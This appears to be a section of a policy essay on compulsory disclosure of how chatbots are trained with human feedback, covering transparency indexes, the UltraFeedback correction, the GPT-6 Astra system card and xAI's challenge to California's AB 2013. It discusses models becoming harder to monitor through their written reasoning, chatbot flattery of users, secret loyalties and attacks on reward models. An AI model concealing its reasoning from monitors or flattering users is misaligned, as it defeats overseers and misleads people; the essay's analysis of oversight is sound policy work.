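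Publication can also make things worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that doctors and hospitals there began to favour healthier patients, and that outcomes got worse, especially for sicker people. A developer could similarly improve its published figures by testing its chatbot on easier prompts.

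In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider collect examples of compulsory disclosure failing in lending, medicine, privacy and many other fields. They argue that people rarely read disclosures, often can't understand them and mostly don't want to use them to make decisions. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it.

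Ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to read disclosures about reward weights carefully. If disclosure about human feedback changes anything, it will probably be because someone else reads it.

### What the index scores show

The transparency index described earlier is the only long record of whether AI companies publish more when outsiders ask them to. The average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

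The 2024 edition kept the same 100 questions, so easier questions don't explain the rise. But the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, whereas in 2023 they had searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers released new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and concludes that the index probably contributed to the improvement. This is plausible, since companies released the information in reports they wrote for the index. Some disclosures took little effort, though, such as several companies' clarification that they had used no human labour to create training data. The gains were also uneven, with AI21 Labs rising by 50 points and OpenAI by one.

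The 2025 drop in scores is harder to interpret because both the companies and the questions changed. The table separates the effect of the change in companies, using averages calculated from the published scores.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Companies scored in only one of the two years | 63 (five companies) | 22 (four companies) |

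The average fell by 17 points overall, but by only 6 among the nine companies that appear in both editions. Most of the overall fall came from replacing fairly open companies with secretive ones. Even the 6-point fall is uncertain, because the researchers made many of the questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged.

Of the nine, IBM and Writer improved a good deal and the other seven declined. Mistral fell 37 points partly because the index scored an open model one year and a closed one the next. The clearest evidence of real withdrawal is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered in 2024. Wan and colleagues found, for example, that OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and that AI21 Labs no longer disclosed its carbon emissions or the size of its training data. It is reasonable to infer that several large developers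 became more secretive, but not that the industry lost a third of its openness in a year.

Public questions seem to prompt some answers. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their protections, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. But companies can also stop taking part. Fourteen companies wrote reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025. Of the companies that declined, one replied that its team was too busy, and another that it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

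All of this concerns only the first of the four steps. A company could have released new information on 16 questions without changing how it trained its models.

### A correction that began with published data

Outsiders have found at least one fault in human-feedback-style data because its makers had published it. UltraFeedback, the public dataset in which GPT-4 scored other models' answers, covers about 64,000 prompts. In late 2023 staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the answers by score and read those at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, even though GPT-4 had written scathing critiques of them. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported it, and the dataset's makers corrected the scores that December.

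All four steps worked here within a few weeks. Argilla needed the individual scores and critiques, because a summary such as "GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10" was also true of the faulty data. The case was easy because the makers had nothing to sell and the error helped nobody. By the time the data was corrected, Hugging Face had already trained a chatbot, Zephyr, on preferences derived from the faulty scores, but anyone could then train a better one.

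Similar cases at leading chatbot companies are hard to find. The closest is probably Meta's removal of passages in its internal guidelines that let its chatbots flirt with children, but that followed a leak and questions from Reuters. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update after users had already noticed the model's flattery.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, is a demanding test of whether disclosure changes what developers do. It devotes nearly 30 pages to how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning, including an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and a large increase in the tasks Astra can do without writing out any reasoning.

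People with relevant expertise or authority noticed the disclosure almost at once. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) described a debate among AI safety researchers two days after the date on the card. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well their models can be monitored. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to call for an assessment of the risks.

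OpenAI released the model anyway, calling it "our most aligned model" in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The company gave it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. In terms of the four steps, OpenAI published the information and capable readers understood it, but none of those readers made releasing the model worse for OpenAI than holding it back. That may change in Europe, where the Code of Practice makes such information part of a report to the AI Office, and the European Commission can now order recalls.

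The disclosure was useful even though the release went ahead. A business that uses Astra as an agent now has good reason to check the agent's actions rather than rely on its written reasoning. The disclosure also gave researchers a problem to work on. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Pachocki among its authors, examined how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning, both of which are warning signs. The researchers found that better base models and some architectural changes increase the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase the second. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. OpenAI might have done this research without the criticism, but outsiders now know more about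 which parts of training to ask about.

Davies and Bearman also hope that disclosure will solve a coordination problem. Each developer may be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to keep its models monitorable unless it knows that its competitors are doing the same, and shared reporting could reassure them. But reports of a decline could have the opposite effect. A competitor that read the Astra card learned that a leading company had accepted a large loss of monitorability and released the model within days.

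Companies may also learn to keep quiet. OpenAI attracted this criticism partly because it measured and reported the decline, and a company that ran no such tests would have had no results to explain. So far, the leading developers have continued to disclose such problems. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

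### The charge of transparency theatre

Will Orr argues that the new training-data laws could fail even if every company obeyed them. Knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there, and in Orr's view the reasons determine whose data a company uses, whose interests it protects and who suffers when something goes wrong. Companies build datasets by trial and error, through many small decisions, but afterwards describe the process as though it had been orderly. Readers of such a description can't see that the company had choices, so they can't contest them.

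Orr's main example is the software that AI companies use to collect web pages. A company may disclose in a summary that it collected pages from the public web, but not how its software chose them. Researchers have found that such software can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. Similarly, a company could disclose that it had removed disputed ratings from its preference data without explaining whether it wanted cleaner data, fewer complaints or a particular political slant.

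Orr compares existing summaries to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater", a performance of compliance that makes nobody more accountable. Some of the statements fit that description. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces one in which Google says it uses people's data, including their interactions with the model, in line with its terms of service, its privacy policy and users' settings "where appropriate". Nobody could tell from this whether Google had trained a given model on users' votes.

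According to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), only four providers had published the EU's required summary by March 2026, and all four offered small or open-source models. However, the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August, and providers of models already on the market have until 2027 to comply.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that part of the problem lies in the laws themselves, because lawmakers often require information that can't serve its intended purpose. For example, California makes developers disclose whether their datasets contain personal information. But people who want to know whether a company used their own data would need to search the dataset, and no current policy gives them that right.

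Orr is right that reasons matter, but a company required to publish its reasons could write a respectable one for any decision after the fact, and an outsider would have trouble proving it false. Reasons are more useful if the company records them when it makes the decision, together with what it expects to happen, as designers would in a Reward Report. An auditor could then compare the record with the emails and test results from that week.

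Orr also seems too pessimistic about what outsiders can do with facts alone. Argilla only needed to see UltraFeedback's scores, not to know why anyone had built the dataset that way. Much of what Orr criticises comes from summaries so vague that they barely reveal the facts, let alone the reasons.

### Can expert readers and standard forms repair this?

Defenders of disclosure can reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider that most people don't need to read the documents, as long as some experts do. The strongest evidence comes from pollution reporting. In 1989 the US government first published factories' own reports of the toxic chemicals they had released. Hamilton (1995) found that the companies that owned them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the first day. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest unexpected falls in share price later cut their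 emissions more than others in their industries. Few people living near the factories would have studied the figures, but investors and journalists did.

AI developers have expert readers too. When OpenAI published the system card for its next Astra model in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through it section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), skipping the parts that looked as expected and concentrating on what was new and important. Thousands of people can rely on one such reader. But even an expert can work only with what a company publishes, which is often too vague to check, as Cotra complains.

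Standard forms could help with that. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on decades of work on companies' environmental and social reports. They recommend that a company decide who a report is for, include whatever could change that reader's decision, and publish it regularly in a format that allows comparison with other companies and earlier years. Neither author is neutral, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which is promoting its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients. Still, there is good experimental evidence that format matters. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, gave more than 800 mortgage customers either the usual disclosure forms or a redesigned one. People with the usual forms answered 61% of questions about the loan correctly, compared with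 80% for people with the new form.

Using the same test makes companies' results comparable, but a company that knows the exact test can train its model to pass it. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests for written reasoning to developers, partly for this reason and partly so that developers can adopt better methods as they appear. A standard could instead fix the questions and the units while an auditor chose new test prompts each time. This would also make it harder for developers to pick easy cases, as the surgeons did.

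Better disclosure forms and expert readers mainly improve understanding. But specialists understood the problem with Astra within days and had no way to make OpenAI act on it. Large business customers may be in a stronger position. Before signing a contract, a bank can ask how a developer handled disagreements among its raters. If the answer is poor, the bank can buy from someone else, and the developer would know which answer lost it the sale.

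## Should disclosure be compulsory?

A bank negotiating a large contract can insist on knowing how a developer handled disagreements among its raters, but someone who uses a free chatbot, or a patient whose doctor consults one, can't. Supporters of a legal duty to disclose want users and patients to have that information too. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the most prominent opponent and has asked a US appeals court to block California's law on training data.

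### The case for a legal duty

Without a law, companies disclose very different amounts and can stop whenever they like, as the transparency index suggests. A legal fellow quoted in the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies that build the systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. The institute's support for a law that compels companies to speak is unusual because the institute defends free speech.

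Some economists would argue that no law is needed. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose quality voluntarily. Suppose that five chatbots flatter users in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of conversations, and that customers assume any developer who hasn't published its rate is at the average for those who haven't, which is 6% at first. The developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing. The remaining three now average 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. The last two average 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes, and customers can infer that the remaining developer's chatbot is the worst.

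Chatbot companies haven't behaved like this, probably because the conditions don't hold. Customers have to notice when a company is silent and think less of it for that, and they have to be able to trust the figures that others publish. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people were not suspicious enough when someone chose to withhold information. Few chatbot users even know that companies could publish how often their raters agree.

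The coordination problem that Davies and Bearman describe also applies to disclosure, because the first company to be candid may suffer for it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If every developer had to publish the same measurement, a company would no longer stand out just for being candid.

Readers also need reports they can compare, as Allison-Hope and Wallace argue. Their advice is for companies, not legislators, and an industry body could in principle write a common reporting form. But each company would prefer the form that made it look best. A company that measured agreement between raters on easy questions might report 85%, while one that used disputed questions might report 65%, and neither would be keen to change its method.

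The last argument is about rights more than markets. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, argues that AI systems will make millions of consequential decisions a day, so how developers trained them is a matter of public interest. Cotra's example is a secret loyalty, where a company trains a model to favour the company's interests once governments and armies depend on it. This argument covers people who never chose to use the chatbot and whom better contracts between companies would not help. It supports a right to know what shaped the model, but not to read every record.

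### Secrets and free-riding

xAI says that California's law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The economic argument behind this is respectable. If a developer spends $20 million finding the mix of rewards that makes a good tutor, and competitors can read the recipe the next day, the next developer has less reason to spend the money.

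How much a company loses by disclosing depends on how detailed the disclosure is. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that a company with a clever new way to filter data can disclose that it filters data without revealing the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have both posted the summaries that California requires, apparently without harm.

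Most facts about raters are similarly harmless, but a competitor could learn a good deal from the grading rubrics or the exact weight on each reward signal. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep some items from competitors, but not to let a company withhold every item from everyone.

### Attackers and people who game the reward

Publishing a reward model is riskier than publishing an agreement rate. Anyone with a copy of the model could search for bad text that scores well, or reverse the sign of its scores and train an open model to give the answers that raters rejected. If a developer announced that users' votes had a large weight, supporters of a politician might organise to vote for answers that flatter their candidate.

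Defenders need some of the same information. Hattingh notes that outsiders can use facts about the sources of training data to assess the risk of poisoning. A developer could help them by disclosing its use of votes and the most influence one account can have, without explaining how its filters work. The Allen Institute for AI's public reward model is some evidence that openness need not be disastrous, but few people have a motive to attack a research model. There is a strong case for keeping the reward model, filters and unfixed flaws confidential for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

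### The cost to small developers

If a thorough report costs $300,000 a year, it takes 6% of revenue at a company that earns $5 million and 0.006% at one that earns $5 billion. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that California's AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies. The law even covers individuals who build or substantially modify a system for public use.

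A small developer should usually have less to report. If it trained an open model on one public preference dataset, it could name both and describe its changes in a page. The burden is heavier for a start-up that hires its own raters, and an audit could cost it more than the training did.

Exempting every small company would be a mistake, particularly for systems trained with human feedback. An app with 20 staff and two million lonely users could train a companion chatbot on how long people keep talking to it. Its revenue would be far below the thresholds in state laws on catastrophic risk, but its users would have good reason to ask what the chatbot was rewarded for. Requiring a short disclosure form from every developer, and audits only from those with many users or sensitive uses, would answer most of this objection.

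### Rules for a method that keeps changing

A law based on InstructGPT's training method would already miss much of how developers train chatbots, and legislators are slow to fix such gaps. They could instead require disclosure of every reward signal, whatever its source. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such a rule might also cover AI judges, which a form about human raters would miss.

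AB 2013 lists 12 topics but doesn't limit summaries to them, which leaves room for new methods. xAI argues that this broad wording makes the law too vague to follow. A legislature could instead impose a general duty to disclose and let a specialist body revise the disclosure form every year or two, after consulting developers. Some items would still go out of date between revisions, but that is tolerable if the form also requires developers to describe anything important that it doesn't cover.

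### Records that companies stop keeping

Disclosure laws can also discourage companies from testing for problems. Suppose a test for flattery costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a problem whose publication would cost the company $5 million. If the law covers only what the company knows, running the test costs $1.6 million on average ($0.1 million + 0.3 × $5 million), while skipping it costs nothing, at least until users notice the flattery.

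Lawsuits may already be discouraging openness about training data. Orr says that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be opaque about how they create datasets and what the datasets contain. Companies facing lawsuits over chatbots that encouraged delusions have a similar reason to avoid putting concerns about sycophancy in writing.

The remedy is to require companies to run the test as well as disclose the result. If the fine for skipping the test is well above $1.6 million and inspectors usually notice, the company is better off running it. Legislators could also treat problems that a company reports itself more leniently than those that others discover. US aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it.

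These measures work for the tests and logs that a law names, but they can't make staff write down a suspicion in a chat channel. The best warning about GPT-4o seems to have been a suspicion of this sort. An auditor who interviews staff might hear about one.

### xAI's challenge to California

A court is now considering two further objections, that disclosure laws take companies' property and that they force companies to speak. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) raised them when it sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

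The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In a 1984 case involving the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had a good claim to compensation for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted once the law allowed disclosure.

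xAI makes two versions of this claim. The bolder one is that the law seizes its secrets outright, much as a government might seize land for a road. Hattingh knows of nobody who has ever won such a case over trade secrets. The more orthodox version asks a court to weigh the damage to the company, the public purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. The third factor gives xAI some help, because AB 2013 reaches back to models released since 2022, before the law existed.

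xAI's other main claim relies on the First Amendment, which protects against being forced to speak as well as against being silenced. The result may depend on which of three tests the courts apply.

| Test | What must be true for the law to survive | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that interest tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge |
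| Review of factual commercial disclosures (*Zauderer*) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

xAI also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company while the case went on. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its claims. He did not dismiss the case or make a final ruling that the law is constitutional, although Orr writes that the court denied xAI's challenge. California had also argued that xAI had no right to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal disagreed, partly because the state had not ruled out acting against the company.

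xAI's property argument was too general. The company argued that the differences between AI companies' datasets are valuable, but didn't claim that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long passages of the order. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information. But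 he left open whether further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but to get an injunction it had to be likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so even a decision for California would leave xAI free to continue the case.

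The court's reasoning could still affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that the same logic could limit financial, environmental and safety disclosures in other industries. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but this helps defend the law mainly against the property claim. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

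Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label and calls disclosure the lightest form of regulation. The comparison is fair for AB 2013, which doesn't require developers to release their datasets or source code. If California accepts a label as vague as "food and flavourings", critics such as Orr will say that buyers learn nothing from it, and xAI can use that criticism to argue that the law doesn't advance the state's interest. But requiring a more informative label would strengthen xAI's claim about trade secrets.

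### What this would mean for a law on human feedback

A recent decision on climate reporting gives a better idea of which compulsory disclosures the Ninth Circuit might allow. On 9 November 2026 it let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to disclose indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, and financial risks from climate change (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The court thought the blocked requirements likely violated the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). At a hearing in January, the judges had explored the difference between standardised factual data and narrative that depends on a company's judgement (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral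 Argument*, 2026).

By analogy, a law could probably require developers to publish the number of raters, their pay and how often they agreed. These are countable facts about a company's own operations. An essay on whose values the chatbot reflects, or on its possible harms to society, would be more like the climate risk reports. Unfortunately, some of the most useful items on the checklist by Casper and colleagues, such as expected risks, are partly judgements.

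Raters' instructions are harder to classify as fact or opinion. What they say is a matter of fact, and users have an obvious interest in knowing it, but they also contain a company's views on contested subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit considered another Californian law, which required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found those requirements probably unconstitutional, in part because companies had to describe their policies in terms chosen by the state. A law requiring developers to disclose their existing instructions, unedited, would avoid part of that problem, but a law requiring them to explain how raters should treat "extremism" would not.

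The property claim is strongest for reward models. A company could point to a specific file, show what it cost to make and explain how a competitor would use it, the kind of detail Bernal found missing from xAI's case. Publishing the file would destroy the secret, but if an auditor ran tests on the company's own servers instead, the secret would keep most of its value. A law that covered only future models would be safer still, since after Monsanto's case a company that trained a model under a known disclosure rule could hardly claim to have expected secrecy.

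Confidential reports may also face a less strict First Amendment test. PPC Land reports that Bernal distinguished between telling the public something directly and reporting it to the government. That difference would shrink if the government then published the reports, as California did under its social media law.

### Pressure on what models say

A government that can read the instructions for training a chatbot may want to change them. xAI accuses California of trying to influence its models' answers through their training data. Bernal found nothing in AB 2013 to support this, and noted that the complaint about biased data came from a labour federation, not the law's text.

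The accusation fits the federal purchasing memorandum, M-26-04, better, because an agency can ask a vendor about post-training and can end its contract over uncorrected breaches of the neutrality rule. A company that knows the agency will read its answers may soften its instructions on topics such as climate change or gender before anyone complains, even if no official orders it to.

The best reply is that officials can exert this pressure without disclosure, by testing the chatbot and objecting to its answers. A government is also entitled to choose what it buys. The judge in California thought customers were entitled to consider political bias in training data when choosing a model, so it would be odd to hide the relevant facts from them.

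But this reply doesn't remove the danger, which is greatest when officials see the instructions and the public doesn't. A published instruction can still provoke an attorney general or a president, but everyone can see what the company changed afterwards. Instructions on contested subjects should therefore be public, even though it might be neater to show them only to regulators. Developers should also publish any government request to change how they train a model. The agency that receives confidential reports should have no role in buying chatbots.

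### Weaker and slower duties

Legislators could limit the heaviest duties, such as a full public report, to certain developers. Revenue is easy to measure, but a revenue threshold could miss a popular companion app with 20 staff. A threshold for computing power would miss it too if the app is built on someone else's model. A threshold for users would catch it, but a chatbot for 500 hospital patients might matter more than one that writes jokes for a million people. A sensible rule would combine a threshold for users with a list of sensitive uses, such as therapy and chatbots for children.

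Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company either reports an item or says publicly why it hasn't. Britain has applied this approach to the governance of listed companies since the 1990s. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) found that compliance with the British code rose over time, but that companies departing from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. AI companies might do the same, as Anthropic's stock answer in the transparency index suggests. The rule would work better if each explanation had to name the harm that disclosure would cause, and an auditor checked whether the claim was plausible.

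Delayed publication suits secrets that lose their value quickly. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, and competitors would presumably gain little from a chatbot's reward weights after that long. But the chatbot's users would also gain little. If OpenAI had published the reward weights for its April 2025 update 12 months later, the model would already have been gone from ChatGPT for two months. Delayed publication is therefore useful mainly for research, for history, and for checking what the company told auditors at the time.

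### Choosing the audience first

Allison-Hope and Wallace first consider who will read a disclosure. Investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers make different decisions, so one report is unlikely to serve them all. The Partnership on AI's draft *Disclosure Recommendations*, which were open for comment in September 2026, apply this approach to companies' financial, sustainability and other public reports.

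The recommendations don't establish who should see a reward model, but the same method can be used to decide. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot needs to know whether its developer rewards long conversations, but doesn't need the 240,000 comparison records that an auditor would use to check the developer's claim. The table assigns the main items according to what each group needs. "Regulator" means the body that supervises developers, and "on request" means during an investigation.

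| Item | Public | Auditor | Regulator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' countries, pay and protection | Totals, with small groups merged | Individual records and invoices | Individual records on request | Totals reveal little to competitors, but records could identify people |
| Raters' instructions | Dated text, without trick questions or dangerous examples | Everything | Omitted parts on request | If only officials read them, officials can press for changes unseen |
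| Agreement between raters | Rates by topic and group | Raw comparisons | Audit results | The rates are factual and an auditor can check them |
| Users' chats and votes | What the developer uses, how, and since when | Protected samples and logs | Notice of major changes | Users need this to decide whether to opt out |
| Reward model | Its base model and test results | The ability to run it on the developer's servers | Audit results, access on request | Competitors could copy it and attackers could search it for flaws |
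| Mix of reward signals | Each signal, and the direction and effect of changes | Exact weights and typical spreads | Exact weights on request | Exact figures may be trade secrets, but the effects concern users |
| AI judges | Name, principles and agreement with people | Full rubrics and prompts | Rubrics on request | Principles show intentions, while rubrics may be expensive to develop |
| Loopholes and rewards applied to reasoning | Share of tasks or episodes affected | Tasks, logs and transcripts | Prompt notice of serious cases | A percentage gives competitors little, but the details could help attackers |
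| Unfixed flaws | Number and general kind | Full details | Full details of serious flaws | Publishing the details could help people exploit them |
| Government requests to change training | The request and the response | Supporting correspondence | No special access | The public can't judge pressure that it can't see |

A scheme like this depends heavily on its auditors, because the public column contains few figures that readers could check themselves. It also needs a rule for settling disputes, or companies will call everything in the middle column a secret and press the auditor to see less of it. An independent official could settle each dispute within a fixed time, after hearing the company's reasons in private.

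### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, proposed going much further. Its *Plan A* is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. As Cotra explains, under the plan anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Even the researchers would have no access to the models' weights, and customers' data would remain private.

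Cotra likes the idea of compulsory public disclosure because of the difficulties METR had with its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance by linking it to the risk of losing control of AI. It couldn't simply ask them to describe their training in detail, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. If the information were public, nobody would need to guess beforehand which facts would matter, and researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could raise the alarm.

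Inspection of the training code and reward model would suit human feedback well. In April 2025, outsiders had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had just added users' votes to the reward, but an inspector browsing the training code might have noticed. The inspector could also have compared the reward model's scores for candid and flattering answers without taking a copy of the model. The ratings would be harder to open to inspection because many come from private chats, and raters would need protection too.

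Cotra acknowledges that the plan would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A country that adopted the plan alone would make these sacrifices without getting the agreement meant to justify them. Cotra expects a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop. That system could still borrow one feature of the plan by giving auditors a legal right to ask open-ended questions about training without first proving that the answers will matter.
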